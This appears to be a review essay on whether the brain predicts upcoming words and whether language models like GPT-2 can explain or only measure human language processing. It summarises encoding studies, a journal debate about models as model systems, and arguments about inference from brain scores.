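Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, also doubt that pre-onset encoding shows prediction, but for a different reason. They analysed the same Sherlock Holmes recordings and the podcast recordings of Goldstein and colleagues. They kept the training and test sections apart in time, whereas Goldstein and colleagues held out words at random. Pre-onset encoding appeared in both datasets, up to a second before the word. It remained after Azizpour and colleagues removed each embedding's overlap with the previous eight words (about two seconds). Removing repeated word pairs as well reduced it only slightly.

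They then tested whether brain activity before a word resembles the response to hearing it, reasoning that it should if the brain activates the word in advance. They trained an encoding model on activity about 300 milliseconds after words began, when encoding was strongest, and tested it on earlier and later moments without retraining. The model worked for only a short time before the word, covering at most 400 milliseconds of the early effect. When they removed from the early activity everything it shared with the later activity, this small overlap disappeared, but most of the encoding before word onset remained.

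Azizpour and colleagues also adapted the test that Caucheteux and colleagues had used with fMRI. The embedding of the next word improved predictions of brain activity only from about 250 milliseconds after the current word began. Words in the recordings began about 230 to 240 milliseconds apart, so the next word had already started by then. Embeddings of past words, however, improved the predictions at the start of the current word. Azizpour and colleagues suggest that fMRI found longer forecasts because each image covers 1.5 seconds, or about four words of the stories, so it may reflect the general meaning of a passage more than single words.

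### Where the two critiques differ

Schönmann and colleagues argue that pre-onset encoding can come from the speech itself, so it cannot establish whether the brain predicts. Azizpour and colleagues go further and present evidence against pre-activation. The two papers also differ on statistical controls. Azizpour and colleagues found that pre-onset encoding survived such controls, and first took this as a sign that correlations between neighbouring embeddings do not cause it. But it can also survive them in the sound recordings, which involve no prediction. In their reply to reviewers, Azizpour and colleagues accept that remaining patterns, such as words that tend to occur together, might explain it. This brings the two papers, which share an author, Jakub Szewczyk, close to agreement on the source of the effect.

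Researchers still disagree about whether the brain predicts the next word. The journal *eLife*, which published *Reassessing prediction in the brain* with its reviews, called the findings valuable but the evidence incomplete. One reviewer objected that testing whether the brain's code for a word carries over to the time before the word is heard excludes only one version of prediction, in which the brain produces its response to the word early. A prediction could instead take another form, such as a rough idea of the meaning or a spread of probabilities over many words, and change into the usual response when the word arrives. The results also show that the code for a word keeps changing after people hear it, so it is unclear which stage an early copy should resemble.

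Azizpour and colleagues accept this limit on their test, but reply that the test with future words does not depend on any particular code. If the brain represented the next word in any form that a linear regression could read, adding that word's embedding should have helped predict brain activity before the word arrived. This is a better argument, but GPT-2's embedding of the current word already contains information about likely next words, so the real next word might add little even if the brain did predict it. This explanation probably cannot fully account for the result, which was the same with GloVe embeddings. Those reflect which words tend to occur together, but not what GPT-2 expects next in a particular sentence.

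The result is harder to reconcile with Goldstein and colleagues' finding that the coming word does add something to the previous one, because both teams analysed the podcast recordings. Goldstein and colleagues used random test sets, which may have contributed to the difference, since shuffled splits can inflate scores. Azizpour and colleagues also left out all words that GPT-2 splits into several tokens. Another reviewer pointed out that this favours short, common words, which people may predict differently from longer, more meaningful ones. The reviewer also asked for significance tests, and Azizpour's team has promised to add them and to include the longer words.

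### Experiments that could decide

Antonello argues that encoding models only reveal correlations and that the field needs experiments that intervene. For instance, if people activate an expected word before hearing it, disturbing activity in their language areas just before the word should slow them more when they expected it. But the disturbance might also slow them by impairing their memory of the sentence so far.

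An alternative is to choose sentences in which the current words do not help predict the expected one. In an invented example, most people would expect "kite" after "All week the boy had waited for wind, and now he ran to fetch his", but "sled" if "snow" replaced "wind". An experimenter could use the same recording for everything after "wind" or "snow", so the sounds just before the expected word would be identical. If brain activity still differed, a regression's reliance on the current words could not explain the difference. But the listener may be remembering wind or snow, so the experiment also needs different openings that lead to the same word.

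Wang and others used such openings in an MEG experiment, reported in *Specific lexico-semantic predictions are associated with unique spatial and temporal patterns* (2018). People read pairs of Chinese sentences that led them to expect the same final word, although only one sentence of each pair ended with it. From 880 to 485 milliseconds before the final word appeared, patterns of brain activity were more alike between sentences that led people to expect the same word than between sentences that led them to expect different words. Each word stayed on the screen for 200 milliseconds, followed by 800 milliseconds of blank screen, so the effect began about 120 milliseconds after the previous word appeared.

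This is better evidence than pre-onset encoding in a podcast, because the experimenters chose the sentences to separate the expected word from the word that arrived. But at one word per second, people have time to guess deliberately, which they may not do in ordinary listening. Two sentences that lead to "kite" are also likely to be about similar things, so their shared subject could produce the similar brain activity.

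Two sentences can predict the same word without sharing a subject if the word has two unrelated meanings. "The player stepped up to the plate and swung his" and "Out of the dark cave flew a" both lead to "bat". *Hyper-speed meaning and form predictions* (2025) discusses a later study by Wang's group that used such words, and objects that people process them more slowly than others, which could distort the timing. Similar activity before "bat" in both sentences would show only that people had activated the word's sound or spelling, and the experiment with "a" and "an" found little sign of this.

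No single design avoids all these problems. A convincing test would present such sentences at normal speaking speed, end many of them with an unexpected word, and run the same analysis on the sound recording to check that it finds nothing there. The researchers would also have to decide, before seeing the data, what counts as a prediction. If they require the early activity to match the response to the word itself, finding a match would be strong evidence of pre-activation, but the brain could still be predicting in another form if they found none.

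## Whether a language model can explain human prediction or only measure it

Brain recordings have not settled whether listeners predict the next word. Even if listeners do, researchers would still have to show that people predict it the way a language model does, and they disagree about what could show that. In 2026 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published an article by the linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald on what language models can reveal about human language, along with 25 commentaries by other researchers and a reply.

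### The precedent of vision

In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) propose using language models as model systems, biologists' term for organisms, such as mice, that they study to learn about other organisms. They reject both the view that language models have as little to do with human language as submarines have to do with fish and the view that the models' success makes linguistic theory unnecessary.

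Their precedent comes from vision research. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that neurons at an early stage of visual processing respond to edges. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that an artificial network develops similar edge detectors when trained to represent images accurately with only a few units active. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues studied a type of network that engineers had designed to label photographs, not to imitate the brain. The network formed edge detectors in its early layers when trained to recognize objects, and its later layers resembled later stages of visual processing in primates.

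Rosa Cao and Yamins explain this success with what they call the contravariance principle. The more requirements a solution must meet at once, the fewer solutions there are, so systems that solve a hard problem probably resemble each other. Sorting a list of numbers is easy, and programmers have invented scores of methods, so we can't infer much about how two programs work from the fact that both can sort. Object recognition has to be fast and reliable in any light, and few designs can manage that. Futrell and Mahowald note that the visual systems of octopuses and other cephalopods share core features with those of primates, even though they evolved separately.

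They argue that using language is hard in the same way, because a speaker has to store a vocabulary, cope with new sentences and do it all quickly. So they expect brains and transformers to have something in common. One candidate is the attention mechanism, which resembles cue-based retrieval, an older theory of human memory in which a reader who reaches a verb searches memory for a word with the right features, such as a plural subject. They concede that the evidence is less clear than in vision, partly because no other animal has language, so nobody can obtain the detailed recordings that vision researchers get from monkeys.

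The principle supports their expectation only as far as people and models face the same demands. Large models have a more exact memory than readers do and learn from far more text, so they can solve the problem in ways that people can't. Inverse scaling is consistent with their doing so, but it concerns only the models' predictions, and two systems could predict differently and still share some of their inner workings.

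### Resnik's aliens

The linguist Philip Resnik thinks the comparison with model organisms is overstated. In *Are Language Models Models?* (Resnik, 2026), he requires a model not only to predict well but also to have parts and relations that correspond to those in the real system. He applies this standard at each of Marr's three levels.

Resnik sees little to discuss at the level of physical realization. Modern neural networks descend from research that gave up on copying biology. The psychologist Jay McClelland, one of its pioneers, recalls that Geoffrey Hinton talked his group out of looking to the brain for inspiration. Resnik accepts that Futrell and Mahowald don't claim a match at this level.

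Resnik doubts that hard problems force systems to use similar procedures. Sharks and dolphins catch similar prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins listen for echoes. The principle may also fit language poorly, because he regards language as several very different problems, not one problem with competing demands. He adds that medical researchers choose model organisms for the mechanisms they share with humans, not for their performance. They use mice to study tumours because mice and humans share cancer-gene pathways, and ferrets to study influenza because ferret lungs work like ours. They had solid evidence of the shared mechanism before they relied on the animal.

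Resnik then imagines two aliens whose species evolved separately from ours for billions of years. Within a year of landing, they have read nearly everything ever written and become superb conversationalists, and they let scientists examine their brains. Resnik sees no reason to expect those brains to work like ours. He uses the term "argument from amazingness" for the inference that because a system does something very human very well, it must do it in a human way.

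At the remaining level, which describes the problem the system solves, he complains that researchers are too fond of a single elegant principle. He argues that evolution patches new abilities onto old parts, and that researchers still have to connect any such principle to what specialized parts of the brain do in real time. This is his weakest objection, because every theory at this level leaves that work undone, including Levy's account of readers who update their beliefs.

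Resnik would use language models as tools. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues, for example, had a model write many possible continuations of a sentence and used them to separate what a reader anticipates from how the reader responds once the next word appears. Hahn and colleagues used probabilities from GPT-2 in their theory of limited memory. These uses depend on the text or probabilities the model produces and don't require the model to resemble a mind.

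### What the probabilities leave out

In *Across the Levels of Analysis*, Sathvik Nair and Colin Phillips (2026) compare surprisal theory with the derivational theory of complexity. Psycholinguists working on that theory in the 1960s hoped that the time people need for a sentence would depend on how many grammatical transformations linguists used to derive it. The theory is now a standard cautionary tale, although some of its findings about which constructions are harder have lasted. Nair and Phillips see surprisal theory as another attempt to tie a general measure of difficulty to a general measure of complexity, with much better data and estimates.

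They also stress that predictability effects in a language model can come only from its probabilities, whereas in people they may have several causes. Jakub Szewczyk and Kara Federmeier, for instance, concluded in 2022 that a word's probability and the logarithm of its probability each account for part of the brain's response, which would be odd if a single process produced the effect. Language models also capture poorly how people process sentences that swap who did what to whom, and illusions in which readers accept an ungrammatical or nonsensical sentence. Psycholinguists learned about such cases from controlled experiments, often with the help of small models whose parts they could interpret.

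Nair and Phillips want more models that specify the steps a reader goes through. Their preferred examples use predictive coding, a theory in which each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below it and receives back only the errors. One such model reproduces many N400 findings. Another, published by Ohams and colleagues in 2026, predicts reading times for ordinary prose about as well as language models of similar size. Reading times alone therefore give no reason to prefer it, but researchers can say what each of its parts represents. Nair and Resnik both co-wrote the Ohams paper, so each is partly recommending their own work in their commentary.

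### The reply about sharks

Futrell and Mahowald (2026) accept the thought experiment but draw the opposite conclusion in their reply to the commentaries, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* They argue that if sharks with easily examined brains landed among dolphin scientists who studied hunting, the scientists would learn which of their assumptions about catching prey were wrong and whether a more abstract description covers both animals.

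Futrell and Mahowald also think psycholinguists have divided language into too many separate problems, since experiments from the 1990s suggest that people use grammar, meaning and context together. They think evidence should settle whether brains and transformers converge, and they most trust evidence from interventions, in which researchers change something inside a network and observe how its output changes. Sasha Boguraev and colleagues used this method to find shared internal structure for several English constructions in which a word appears away from its usual place, as "what" does in "What did she buy?". They also warn that a sufficiently flexible method of this kind can find structure that is not there.

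The dolphin example is a reply to anyone who thinks language models are irrelevant to the study of people, but not to Resnik. Dolphin scientists would learn from sharks by contrast, because dolphins use echoes and sharks don't. Influenza researchers learn from ferrets because ferret lungs work like human lungs. Calling language models "model systems" suggests that they help psycholinguists in the way ferrets help influenza researchers. Until interventions or other evidence reveal corresponding parts in models and people, their help is more like what dolphin scientists would get from sharks.

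### Affirming the consequent

High brain scores might seem to be the missing evidence of correspondence. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine the reasoning behind that step. In the literature it often has this form:

- If a model's activity correlates with brain data, the model does what people do.
- This model's activity correlates with brain data.
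- Therefore this model does what people do.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is false, and Guest and Martin think no scientist would defend it if asked. The true premise is the converse, that if a model does what people do, it will correlate with brain data. The conclusion doesn't follow from that premise, and inferring it anyway is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

They illustrate this with two clocks that have identical faces, one run by cogs and the other by a microchip. Both show the time, but you couldn't learn how the digital clock works by opening the clockwork one. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

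Guest and Martin also point out that researchers are inconsistent, because they count a network's successes as evidence that it resembles people but hardly count its failures as evidence against this. For example, engineers can alter the pixels of a photograph of a panda so slightly that people notice nothing, and an image-recognition network will then label it a gibbon. Anyone who believed the false premise would have to conclude that the network had never matched human data at all, but researchers conclude instead that it needs adjusting.

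Most of their examples concern vision, but they also discuss an early version of Goldstein and colleagues' podcast study. They object to its description of language models as a "biologically feasible" framework for studying the brain, because nobody yet knows the brain's mechanisms well enough to judge. They credit Goldstein and colleagues with acknowledging that the models may succeed by memorizing and interpolating.

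### Whether it is the best explanation

Scientists can reply that they are inferring the best explanation of the evidence, as doctors, detectives and geologists do, rather than attempting a deductive proof. This kind of inference, called abduction, has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin agree that the form is the same, but answer in a few sentences that abduction needs a selection of good explanations to choose from, and that the field may not have one yet.

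Probability theory makes it possible to say how much a good brain score should count. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a model works like the brain in some stated respect, and let $E$ be the good score. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose a researcher initially gives $H$ a probability of 20%, or odds of 0.25, and is 90% sure of a good score if $H$ is true. If a good score would be only 10% likely when $H$ is false, observing one raises the odds to 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 and the probability to 69%. If it would be 80% likely when $H$ is false, observing one raises the odds only to 0.25 × 1.125 = 0.28 and the probability to 22%. The inference is deductively invalid in both cases, but a good score is substantial evidence for $H$ only if it would be unlikely when $H$ is false.

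Much of the evidence about language models and the brain resembles the weaker case. Antonello and Huth found that features useful for translating English into German also correlate with high brain scores. A sentence's position and length account for much of the brain activity that GPT-2 predicts in three influential datasets. The embedding of an upcoming word predicts the sound of the speech before it, even though a sound recording cannot predict upcoming words. Each of these findings makes it more likely that the original result would appear even if the model worked nothing like a brain.

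A stronger inference would start from a result that rival explanations make improbable. Researchers could look inside a network, derive an unexpected prediction about people, and then test it in an experiment. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2021 study by Yair Lakretz and colleagues in which strategies found inside networks led to correct new predictions about human performance. This is better evidence than a correlation with existing recordings, because a model with a different mechanism would probably not have led researchers to the experiment. Researchers would also have to state beforehand which failures would count against the resemblance between the network and people, and test the language model against serious competitors, such as predictive coding models.

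Background knowledge matters as well. Guest and Martin borrow an example from the philosopher John Norton. A chemist who measures the melting point of one sample of an element can infer the melting point of every sample, but can't do the same with one piece of wax, because waxes are mixtures. The two inferences have the same form, but what chemists already know about elements and waxes justifies only the first. Influenza researchers have that kind of knowledge about ferret lungs, but nobody yet has it about transformers and the language areas of the brain.

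### Whether surprisal is neutral about the mind

A researcher who only wants to measure expectations may not need to know how the mind represents language. In Levy's derivation, surprisal equals the size of the reader's update whether the analyses are grammatical trees, meanings, records of who has been mentioned in a conversation, lists of numbers, or something else. Futrell, Gibson and Levy (2020) therefore called surprisal theory "representation-agnostic" and counted this as an advantage, since the theory can be right whichever kind of representation the mind uses.

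Buxó-Lugo and colleagues object that the equation loses this neutrality once a particular model supplies the probabilities. They had found that Pythia and GPT-2 compute very similar probabilities for human cloze answers in different ways. In a second experiment, they extracted the ten most likely continuations for each of 2,398 sentence openings from the Provo corpus, at every layer of Pythia, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They then counted how many of the ten were words in a standard list.

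| Model | Real words among the ten likeliest continuations, from first layer to last |
|---|---|
| Pythia | very few at first, then a rapid rise that levels off around layer 10 of 13 |
| RoBERTa | many at first, few in the middle layers, many at the end |
| GPT-2 | fairly many throughout, with a drop just before the last layer and a sharp rise at the end |

One opening describes Easter Island's ecosystem as suffering when Europeans discovered it, and stops before naming the cause. At Pythia's second layer, nearly all the most likely continuations are strings of brackets and other symbols. At its last layer they include "the", "a", "climate" and "disease", and at RoBERTa's last layer they include "deforestation", "pollution" and "erosion".

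Some of this contrast may come from the method. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same table of numbers to turn words into internal states and back, while Pythia has a separate table for each direction. The method applies the output table to every layer, so it could produce nonsense from Pythia's early layers even if they contain much the same information as GPT-2's. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues attribute Pythia's pattern to the separate tables. Their general point still holds, because nobody would expect a model that uses words on both sides of a gap to work exactly like one that uses only the words before it.

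They add that improving a model's fit by weakening its memory, or by calculating probabilities over characters instead of tokens, changes its procedure. A researcher who does this because the procedure matters cannot also claim to be neutral about it.

The most worrying example from Buxó-Lugo and colleagues is an error in the Natural Stories corpus. In May 2025 its maintainers announced that the original self-paced reading times were misaligned by one position, and advised researchers to rerun their analyses. More than 120 papers cite the corpus, and both Shain and colleagues and Oh and Schuler used it before the correction. Surprisal had fitted the misaligned times well, which Buxó-Lugo and colleagues think should have made researchers ask what surprisal was measuring. A less alarming explanation is that slowdowns in self-paced reading spill over to later words, and the regressions include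 the surprisals of neighbouring words. These may have absorbed much of the shift, but years of good fits still did not reveal the error.

Cotterell grants that this argument "has some substance" but thinks it would rule out every measurement of a theory at this level. Hale's grammar, for example, needed a parser, which also makes choices that the theory doesn't settle. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues foresaw this reply and limit their objection to black boxes, meaning systems whose workings nobody understands. Cotterell doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between those and other models.

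The two clocks are equally good for telling the time if they agree, even though one has cogs and the other a chip. Different internal workings are therefore no objection to using a language model as a measuring instrument. Different readings would be a problem, and language models do produce them, especially for rare words, where larger models' surprisals are lower. Researchers can check for such disagreements without examining the models' internal workings, by repeating an analysis with several models. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues are right about explanation, because we can't infer what is inside two clocks from the fact that they agree.

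### Proofs of possibility

The models can still settle one kind of question about the mind, whether something can be done at all. In 1957 Noam Chomsky argued that no statistical model could distinguish "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from the same words in reverse, since neither had occurred in English. As late as 2011, Robert Berwick and colleagues doubted that recurrent networks could do much better than counts of word pairs. GPT-2 now gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after every tested opening like "The keys to the cabinet", and gives "is" the higher probability after 79% of the matching openings with a singular subject. People choose the right verb in such sentences about 85% of the time. Futrell and Mahowald take this as proof that a system can handle grammatical structure without having it built in.

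Critics compare neural networks to the epicycles, or circles on circles, with which Ptolemy described the planets. Enough epicycles can trace any path, so tracing the right one explains nothing. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues partly answer this objection with an experiment in which they trained networks on English-like text where the verb always stood right next to its subject. The text was therefore equally consistent with a rule that the verb agrees with its subject and a rule that it agrees with the nearest noun. When tested on sentences such as "The key to the cabinets is on the table", the networks made the verb agree with the subject, as people do. The ability to learn any pattern would not by itself explain why they followed that rule.

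A proof of this kind holds only for the conditions under which the system succeeded. As Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge, models generally learn from far more words than a child hears, so a large model's success does not show whether a child's experience would be enough.

The GPT-2 that researchers retrained on garden-path sentences shows that next-word probabilities can account for most of the slowdown these sentences cause, whether or not readers share the model's probabilities. The predictive coding model of Ohams and colleagues shows that a system built on quite different principles can predict ordinary reading times about as well as a language model of its size. Both kinds of system are therefore possible accounts of how people read, though a reader's mind may work like neither.
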